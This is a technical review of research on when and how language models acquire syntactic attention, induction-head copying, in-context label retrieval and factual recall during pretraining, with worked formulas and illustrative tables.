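An attention head gives each word a set of weights over other words, and researchers can treat the word with the largest weight as a guess at its syntactic parent. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examined BERT's 144 heads in this way. Some heads identified one relation, such as direct objects or determiners, with over 75% accuracy, but no head did well on many relations. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) also found that no single head parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

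Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore combined heads. They use the term syntactic attention structure for the tendency of some heads to specialise in particular grammatical relations, and measure it in three steps:

1. For each head and each word, take the other word with the largest attention weight, in either direction, as the predicted parent.
2. For each type of relation, choose the head that is right most often.
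3. Calculate the share of words for which the chosen head predicts the right parent. This is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS).

Suppose the best heads for determiners, adjectives and objects link their words to the correct parents in the example sentence, but the best head for subjects links "bird" to "the". Three of the four parents are correct, so the UAS is 75%.

The score uses a different attention head for each relation, so it requires text with the relations already labelled. It shows whether suitable heads exist, but not whether the model could combine them to parse a new sentence.

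### The jump in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained three BERT models with different seeds on books and Wikipedia, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In all three, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 (2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens). UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs, began to rise sharply after that, while the loss was still falling.

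To date these turns, they looked for the point where a curve accelerates most:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f(t) is the score at step t and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the rise just after t, and the second is the rise just before it. The table applies the formula to invented scores, with Δ set to 5,000.

| Step | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
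|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAS (%) | 20 | 21 | 23 | 45 | 52 | 53 |
| Acceleration of UAS | – | 1 | **20** | −15 | −6 | – |
| BLiMP accuracy (%) | 54 | 54 | 55 | 57 | 66 | 69 |
| Acceleration of BLiMP | – | 1 | 1 | **7** | −6 | – |

UAS rises by 2 points in the 5,000 steps before step 20,000 and by 22 points in the 5,000 steps after it. The difference of 20 is the largest in its row, so the break in UAS is at step 20,000. A break therefore marks the start of a steep climb rather than its middle. The break in BLiMP is at step 25,000, only one checkpoint later, so the real delay in this example could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 10,000 steps.

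The jumps in BERT did not depend on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the average attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence, and both new measures still rose abruptly. The jumps also remained when they plotted the scores against the size of the weights, their distance from their initial values, or the total distance they had moved. The learning-rate warm-up had already ended by step 10,000. The loss drops between steps 20,000 and 30,000, which is less than a doubling, so the drop is steep even on a logarithmic axis.

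The order of the two jumps is less certain. In the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints, both seem to have happened within the first 20,000 steps, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first. The evidence that syntactic attention comes first in BERT therefore comes from only three runs.

*DecBERT* (2022) compared BERT models with and without position embeddings, which encode word order. Early in training, the two had almost the same loss, so the normal model was apparently not yet using word order. Its loss then fell rapidly, while the other model's began to level off. The drop in loss may therefore come from learning to use word order more generally, with syntactic attention as one result of that learning rather than the main cause of the drop.

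### Penalising and rewarding syntactic attention

To test whether syntactic attention contributes to grammar, Chen and colleagues changed what the models were trained to minimise:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

A separate parser identified the links in the training text. For each linked pair, they added the largest weight that any head gave in one direction to the largest in the other. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Each model received some extra training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before the test.

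| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Prediction loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is too strong as a claim about grammar in general. The penalised models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over chance on BLiMP, where random guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues also accept that the penalised models eventually developed other ways to represent some of what they had lost.

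Rewarding syntactic attention lowered the loss early on but left the models much worse at prediction later, and it did not improve their grammar. Among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. These results would make sense if a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention. Consistent with this, BLiMP accuracy in the rewarded runs started to climb before UAS levelled off.

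Syntactic attention also seems to compete with another way of predicting words. When training penalized syntactic attention, the loss began to fall earlier, at around step 6,000. At about the same time, the models got better at filling in masked words within long stretches of text, and they improved on short stretches only later. Their attention depended less on how close a word was. Chen and colleagues infer that these models were relying on distant words related in meaning.

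If the two strategies compete, delaying one might help the other. Models that had the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps developed syntactic attention earlier and more strongly than normal models. Removing the penalty at around step 6,000, while the models were learning the alternative strategy, produced the worst models. When Chen and colleagues removed it much later, UAS never jumped.

The benefit of a brief penalty was small. The loss improved by 0.02, the difference in BLiMP accuracy was within the margin of error, and the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues also chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss, which biases the comparison in its favour. The much larger harm from badly timed changes is better evidence of competition.

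A bigger problem is that grammatically linked words are often next to each other. Penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general, and the penalised models did attend less to each word's nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A matching penalty on words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help to separate the effect of syntactic attention from that of attention to nearby words.

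### Do next-token models follow the same sequence?

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted UAS to three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They dated the jump in UAS to the first checkpoint above a fixed threshold, a method less sensitive to small fluctuations than the break-point formula. The jump came at about 512 million tokens, or step 256, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply immediately afterwards.

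This is the same order as in BERT, but much earlier in training. The jump could have begun at any point after step 128, the previous checkpoint. Around this time, Pythia models also move from predicting based on word frequencies to predicting based on short word sequences, which alone would raise some BLiMP scores.

Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models and penalised syntactic attention in some of them. Without the penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With a weak penalty, it rose briefly but later fell, and with a penalty ten times stronger, it hardly rose at all. From then on, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the strong penalty.

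The graded effect is good evidence that the BERT result is not limited to masked models. However, the penalty has the same ambiguity about nearby words, and nobody has shown the effect in a model the size of Pythia-1B. BLiMP accuracy in the GPT-2 models also began to rise at about 4 million tokens, well before UAS jumped, so something else must have caused part of the early improvement.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied individual grammatical rules in models with 35 to 130 million parameters, using checkpoints saved every 100 steps. For "this sketch" and "this sketches", for example, they measured how much attention the noun gave to "this". As accuracy on a rule improved, attention to the relevant word rose in a few heads, which differed from rule to rule. The largest increase was in an early layer for determiners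 and nouns, and in later layers for subjects and verbs. The training loss fell smoothly, so attention can reorganise without the sudden drop in loss seen in BERT.

They also separated test items by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five of the six rules they could test, models reached 80% accuracy on items with phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the rest. Random splits of the same sizes did not produce comparable delays. This suggests models learn particular phrases before the general rule, though phrases in the training text probably also contain more common words.

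Slow changes in attention can lead to a sudden improvement in output. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks and found that attention patterns improved gradually while the loss was still flat. Changing the attention directly made the plateau longer or shorter. The tasks did not involve grammar, so the results show a possible mechanism but not whether it operated in BERT.

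### When linguistic features start to matter

UAS measures attention but not the information a model stores in its activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* tracked that information with a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints using one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each checkpoint has its own weights for converting activations into features and back, so researchers can follow a feature across checkpoints even if its representation changes.

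The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would fall if they set the feature to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

relative indirect effect = |effect at this checkpoint| ÷ sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared

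If a feature's effects at three checkpoints were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its relative effects would be 10%, 30% and 60%. These are some of the actual results for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

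Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level. Features for broader grammatical classes became important later than those for particular words, some of them long after accuracy had stopped rising. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, several early features worked in only one language. By the end of training, languages written in the Latin script shared more of their most important features.

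These percentages show when a feature had most of its effect, not how large the effect was. The researchers estimated the effects from gradients and judged by hand what each feature responds to. The comparison includes no checkpoints between 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it can't show whether the late features became important suddenly or gradually. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, with more complex ones appearing later.

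### Do finished models still use these heads?

The attention heads that support subject-verb agreement can change after a model has learned it. Yao and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M by replacing a head's output on a phrase such as "The key to the cabinet" with its output on the same phrase with "keys". At step 2,000 of Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer carried nearly all the information about the subject's number. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier was the most important. In the finished model, replacing that head's output alone moved the model's verb preference 68% of the way towards the other form. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

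In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) found a weaker effect in the smallest GPT-2. They took four heads known to attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a different noun. After "The flower by the bed is", for example, a model that took "bed" as the subject should prefer "made" to "blooming". The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 (the model takes the other noun as the subject) to 1 (it takes the true subject). If these heads controlled the interpretation, the score should have fallen below 0.5.

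Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of statistical simulations, so this measure does not show that the syntactic heads are special. The difference between syntactic and random heads was clearer on a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model carry the same information, or that the syntactic heads were more important earlier in training. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints.

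The two studies may disagree largely because they chose attention heads differently. Yao and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the verb, whereas Timkey and Linzen used heads that other researchers had identified by where they attend. UAS also depends only on where heads attend, so a jump in UAS shows that syntactic attention has appeared, but not how much the model relies on it.

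## Why do copying and in-context skills appear so abruptly?

Copying from earlier in a prompt depends on attention heads that pick out one or two tokens among hundreds. A head that is only slightly better than random at this barely improves the model's predictions, so training strengthens the pattern very slowly at first and then faster. On a single prompt, the probability of the right answer can jump between neighbouring checkpoints, but the jump comes at different times for different prompts. The most direct evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters.

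### How an induction head copies

If a prompt contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. Here is how the two heads handle the sequence "fig boat seven fig":

| Token | fig | boat | seven | fig (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
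| Record from the previous-token head | – | follows "fig" | follows "boat" | follows "seven" |
| Does the record match the current token? | – | **Yes** | No | No |

The induction head attends to "boat" because the record at "boat" matches the current token, and it makes "boat" more probable as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it differs from a stored table of n-gram counts. The induction head uses records written by another head in an earlier layer, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to copy this way.

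### The change that Olsson and colleagues found

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump that did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

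The models' predictions changed in line with the copying rule. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, they got much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that each token could also be matched by the token before it. This replaces the function of the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for copying. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

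For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes coincided, which is less surprising when each model has only about 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues also point out that both changes could result from a more general advance, such as learning to combine heads in different layers.

### The timing on finer checkpoints

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens of their GPT-2 runs and still saw an abrupt change. Accuracy at repeating random sequences rose slightly later than attention to the right token. The delay is partly a scoring effect, since accuracy does not improve until the right token ranks first.

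They fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads begin to form, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence:

steps ≈ 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Differences in batch size and sequence length may explain why Olsson and colleagues found a later window.

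Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. The correlation overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts depend on the number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. They would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of steps poorly.

The training text affected how steep the change was. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on text with fewer repeated token pairs, attention to the right token rose more slowly, but the rise did not start significantly later. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

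No particular batch of text seems to trigger the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured induction in 100-step intervals and found a sharp rise, but the training examples that contributed most to it were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later in the run could replace those from steps 1,400 to 1,500. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that interval.

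Public checkpoints of larger models show the timing less precisely. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured the ratio between the attention heads gave to the token they should copy and the attention they gave to other tokens. For the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia-1B, this ratio was 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000, the next checkpoint in the series. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, at least one head had already reached 125, so much of the change may have been over by then. At least three heads had passed Xu's threshold by 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B, and by 20 billion in OLMoE, a related model whose first public checkpoint comes at that point. In both models, the heads may have formed earlier.

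### Four tests on Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues tested five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. For every task they used one prompt with one correct next token. If the finished model ranked that token first, they counted the capability as having emerged and searched for the first checkpoint that also ranked it first. They placed the emergence point halfway between that checkpoint and the one before it.

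| Task | Prompt | Correct token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A number string, then the same string without its last number | The last number | Emerged at widely different times; every 160M and 410M run succeeded |
| In-context repetition | Text containing "attention", then "atten" | "tion" | Emerged early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number | Emerged earlier in larger models |
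| Indirect object identification | A sentence that names Mary and John, then has John give something to someone | "Mary" | Often absent at around the size of GPT-2 small |

In one 410M run, the probability of the correct token in the copying task stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, concludes that the jump is not an artefact of a threshold, since probability is a continuous measure.

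That rules out a threshold effect, but a chart of probability can still hide progress. On such a chart, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is almost invisible and a rise from 0.01 to 0.6 looks large, yet surprisal falls slightly more in the first case (4.6 nats) than in the second (4.1 nats). A plot of surprisal would show whether the model had been improving on this prompt before the jump.

### Patching attention into the previous checkpoint

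As described earlier, a Pythia checkpoint from just before the jump recovered most of the copying skill when Baherwani and colleagues gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns of the next checkpoint. The same method worked on the other three tasks. A head's output is the product of two matrices:

output = A × V

A contains the attention weights, and V contains the information available from each token. The researchers replaced only A, so the earlier checkpoint kept its own V and all its other weights.

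In the copying example, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that patching just two heads produced most of the gain in probability. The earlier model could therefore already turn the information it attended to into an answer, but it was attending to the wrong place. In the Mary and John task, one head attended heavily to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" after it.

This is not very surprising for copying tasks, because the correct token is already in the prompt and an attention pattern that singles it out nearly determines the answer. The experiment is good evidence that attention was the last missing part in these tasks, but it provides little evidence about skills whose answers are not in the prompt.

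### One prompt or many?

Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts because the same task emerged at different points in training for different prompts. To address the concern that one prompt may not represent a skill, they suggest that a model may learn a general copying method at one time but learn when to apply it at different times for different prompts. If so, different copying prompts should depend on many of the same attention heads.

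They tested this in the seven 410M runs that solved all their copying prompts. For each prompt, they found the 16 heads whose patched attention helped most, then compared these sets between prompts. The overlap (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two sets) averaged 0.229, compared with 0.048 for randomly chosen heads. A typical pair of prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads. In individual runs, the overlap ranged from 0.067, barely above chance, to 0.455.

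This supports a partly shared mechanism, but most of the heads still differed, and the timing still varied. Accuracy averaged over many copying prompts would rise more gradually than accuracy on any single prompt, just as an average over several skills can hide separate jumps.

Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely we can measure the length of a jump. After step 1,000, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump between two of them could have taken up to 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. In a follow-up on newly trained 160M models, Baherwani and colleagues tested for emergence every ten steps, but copying did not emerge in any run within 5,000 steps.

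### Why gradient descent is slow to find sparse attention

An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Because the conversion is exponential, a steady rise in one score can produce a sudden shift in attention. The table shows the weight on one relevant token out of 512 when its score exceeds all the others by x.

| Score advantage (x) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
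|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2% | 1.4% | 10% | 44% | 85% |

The score itself also rises slowly at first. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified model that has to learn both which token matters and how to use it. If w measures how well the model can use the relevant token, then early in training

rate of change of w ≈ (1 + x) ÷ (T√d)

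rate of change of x ≈ w ÷ (T√d)

where T is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's vector. Both w and x start at zero. At first x does not change at all, because attending to the right token brings no benefit until the model can use it. Meanwhile w grows slowly, because the relevant token gets only 1/T of the attention. As each grows, it speeds up the other, and the loss eventually drops sharply. The initial plateau lasts roughly twice as long if the context is twice as long.

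Small transformers behaved similarly on a task that requires an induction head. The task needs sparse attention in two layers, and both attention patterns formed in a single jump. Repeating the relevant token within the context made the jump happen up to four times sooner. In a simpler model, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the drop in loss to the growth of three parameters that together form the induction head. Removing the other 16 parameters did not delay the drop.

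Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on a task where they knew the correct attention pattern. The input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss fell in separate drops as the model learned one output bit after another. At one of these drops, two heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct three bits. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

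Difficulty roughly followed the number of possible patterns. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. Patterns covering about half the bits were the hardest. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is likely to find one sooner.

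This fits with larger Pythia models succeeding earlier on average, but Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads begin to form. Both can be true if small models begin forming these heads as early as large ones but take longer to copy correctly on a particular prompt.

Learning where to attend is probably easier in ordinary text than in the odd-or-even task. In that task, a model that attends to two of the three correct bits still has only a 50% chance of being right, whereas in ordinary text a partly correct attention pattern often helps. Zucchet and colleagues also note that networks without attention can learn abruptly, so sparse attention is not the only possible cause of jumps.

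### Copying, withholding and retrieving in OLMo 2

In-context learning also covers tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts that pair sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. In fully trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, some heads attach the class of each sentence, such as food or film reviews, to its label. Other heads then retrieve the label whose class matches the new sentence. If no label has appeared twice, these retrieval heads tend to attend to the first token of the prompt instead, and the model often doesn't output a label.

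Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B, using 30 prompts with repeated labels and 30 without.

| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21B tokens, the first checkpoint tested | By 42B tokens, the first checkpoint tested |
| Usually withholds a label if none repeats | Between 315B and 839B tokens | By 42B tokens |
| Prefers the label of the matching class | Not by 4T tokens | By 630B tokens |

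Gao and Gao conclude that the parts appear in the order shown, but no single run shows the whole sequence. The 7B model could already copy and withhold at its first tested checkpoint, and the 1B model never learned to retrieve by class. The evidence for retrieval in the 7B model is also modest, since it got 20 of 30 prompts right (67%) at 630 billion tokens. They also tested Pythia-1.4B, which performed at chance at every checkpoint.

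The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether any of these changes was abrupt. In the 1B model, the share of prompts without repeated labels that still got a label fell from 60% to 13% between checkpoints more than 500 billion tokens apart. Xu found a similar-looking jump in the earlier OLMo 1B, where the share of heads attending strongly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Withholding uses this kind of attention, so the two changes may be related, but they come from different models.

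The number of retrieval heads, which copy information from distant parts of a long prompt, can also rise late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted about 100 in OLMo 2 until roughly 2 trillion tokens, after which the number rose about 3.5-fold. These counts come from 45 checkpoints of a single run, so the rise may depend on that run's data or learning-rate schedule.

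Gao and Gao argue that the order of the three behaviours follows from their dependencies, since a model can't withhold a copy before it can copy. But withholding is not a prerequisite for retrieval by class, because six small transformers in their own experiments learned to retrieve without learning to withhold. When the researchers changed the training data so that the correct label was unpredictable unless labels repeated, four of five new models learned the task, and all four also learned to withhold. When withholding appears may therefore depend on how often it helps predict the training text.

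## How does factual recall develop?

Language models learn most facts gradually. Each time a fact appears in the training text, the model gives it a slightly higher probability, then loses part of that gain as it trains on other text. Recall also depends on general mechanisms, mainly attention heads that carry information about a name to the position where the model predicts the answer. In small models trained on invented biographies, recall stayed near zero while these mechanisms formed, then began to rise. Average accuracy over many facts can still climb smoothly because some facts appear much more often than others. Within the same training run, the curves for a single fact, the mechanisms and average accuracy can therefore have three different shapes.

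### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the normal training batches. The models saw some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, with the repeats either word for word or paraphrased. At every step, they measured the log-probability of key phrases from the passages.

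In an experiment on 1B and 7B models, recall of a fact rose within a few steps of each exposure to it and then fell again. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrasing, but the models also forgot faster, so the two ended up at similar levels. The gain per exposure was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B. It was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, even when all the checkpoints trained at the same learning rate. A model late in training therefore knows more facts because it has seen more of them more often, not because it learns them faster. This may not hold before 170 billion tokens, which the experiment did not cover.

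Forgetting slowed down over time. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the peak, then

share of the gain lost between t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

For the 7B model, each tenfold increase in the time since the peak erased 14% to 26% of the original gain. Extrapolating this trend, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would disappear after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. They infer that a model can't learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals than that, however long it trains. But they followed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so the estimate depends heavily on this trend continuing. They also didn't check whether the models could produce the phrases as answers.

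### An example of gain against forgetting

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 before it has seen a fact. Each exposure adds 0.5 nats to the log-probability, and gains from separate exposures add up. After t steps, the model retains a share of 1 − 0.25 × log₁₀ t of the gain from an exposure, which reaches zero at 10,000 steps. The 0.25 is typical of the OLMo results, but the starting probability and the 0.5 nats are invented.

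If the fact appears every 1,000 steps, then just before each new exposure the model retains 25% of the gain from the latest exposure, 17% from the one before, 13% from the one before that, and so on. These shares add up to 86%, so the total gain levels off at 0.43 nats.

| Steps between exposures | Total gain once it levels off (nats) | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 19% |
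| 200 | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A fact that appears ten times as often ends up more than 100 times as probable. Gradual gains and gradual forgetting can therefore produce what looks like a frequency threshold, with the model recalling common facts and hardly ever recalling rarer ones. The model still takes a while to learn the common fact, whose probability is about 0.5% after 10 exposures, 8.5% after 50 and 19% after 100.

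### The plateau before recall

The models that Chang and colleagues used could already recall facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how that ability first forms. They trained small transformers, with 8 layers by default, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the test sentences used wordings that the model had not seen for that person.

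The models first learned which values were common. For example, if people were born in 200 equally common cities, a model that knew only the list of cities would have a loss of 5.3 nats on birthplaces. The loss quickly fell to the level of such a model, stayed there, and then fell again as the models learned where each person was born. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

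To recall a person's birthplace, a model has to combine the parts of the name, look up what it has stored about that person, and pass the relevant detail to the position where it gives the answer. Earlier research attributed the first and last steps to attention heads, and the lookup mainly to feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. During the plateau, the model increasingly attended to the name when it had to give the answer. Until a model does this, training on its wrong answers does little to improve what it stores about that person.

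Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training new models with attention patterns taken from checkpoints of an earlier run. The new models learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and had no plateau with patterns from after it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they focused on words such as "born in" rather than on the name.

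The plateau might also occur because a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details stay the same. This would explain why the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models with borrowed attention patterns needed the same evidence about each person and had no plateau. Models that used recurrence instead of attention went through similar phases, so the bottleneck is not specific to attention heads.

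The plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, presumably because a model can develop the recall mechanism on a few common people and then use it for everyone. It was shortest when a person's frequency was proportional to 1/rank^α with α between 0.6 and 0.8, where the most common person has rank 1. But the model then took longer to learn about the rare people. Training on a subset of the people first and adding everyone else later avoided much of this trade-off.

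Real text is very uneven, which should shorten any such plateau in ordinary pretraining. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* likewise found that the composition of the data determined which phases models went through when learning to compare entities. The biography experiments are good evidence about the mechanism, but they can't show when it forms in a model such as OLMo.

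### Thresholds set by the data mixture and model size

A small model may fail to learn a set of facts, even after many exposures, if they make up too little of its training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture. A 70M model trained on 32 billion tokens memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy improved steadily only when they made up more than 30%. The accuracy of a 410M model, which had four times as many biographies to learn, rose from near zero when they made up 30% of the text to about 80% when they made up 40%. Exact-match scoring did not cause these transitions, because the loss on the biographies showed similar ones.

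Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, the 70M model's accuracy was still near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. For comparison, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 1,000 exposures gave near-perfect memorisation. It also reports a learning curve consistent with that result for invented facts added to the pretraining of 360M models.

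Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by limited capacity. A model that minimises its total loss should store whatever reduces that loss most per unit of capacity. A small model gains more from learning general patterns in web text than from memorising biographies. Larger models have already captured the most useful patterns, so for them biographies become worth storing. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^−α, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is

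threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α + 1)

The measured α of about 0.28 predicts an exponent of 1.28, but the observed exponent was 1.15. At that exponent, a model ten times as large could learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare.

The explanation also predicts that removing biographies should help, because each remaining one then appears more often. Removing nearly half of them raised the 410M model's accuracy from near zero to about 40%, but removing slightly fewer left it near zero.

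Forgetting may also contribute, but at the rate estimated for OLMo-7B it would be too slow to explain this failure. The 70M model saw each biography about once every 170 million tokens, while OLMo-7B was estimated to take at least 70 billion tokens to forget one completely. Either small models forget much faster or their capacity is the limit.

These thresholds come from comparing separate models, so they don't show that any single model learned its biographies suddenly.

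### Frequency and recall in OLMo-7B

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns many well-known facts early. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an OLMo-7B model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 after that. In English, accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 (209 billion tokens) and then hardly rose. Accuracy levelled off even earlier in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, at much lower values, but continued to improve in French, Spanish and Catalan.

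They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents in the training corpus that mention both its subject and its answer. Across all languages, the logarithm of this count correlated only weakly with the probability of recall at steps 5,000 and 10,000. The correlation reached 0.95 by step 30,000 (125 billion tokens) and was 0.93 at step 400,000. The model also recalled some rare facts in languages other than English, mostly because it had learned them in English and could transfer them, especially to languages that share the Latin script. The paper also cites work that links frequency to linear encoding of relations.

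For individual facts, frequency is a weaker guide than these correlations imply. A rule based on frequency alone, with the best cut-off for English (108 documents), correctly predicted 82% of the model's successes and failures. Since the model recalled roughly 80% of the facts, always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate.

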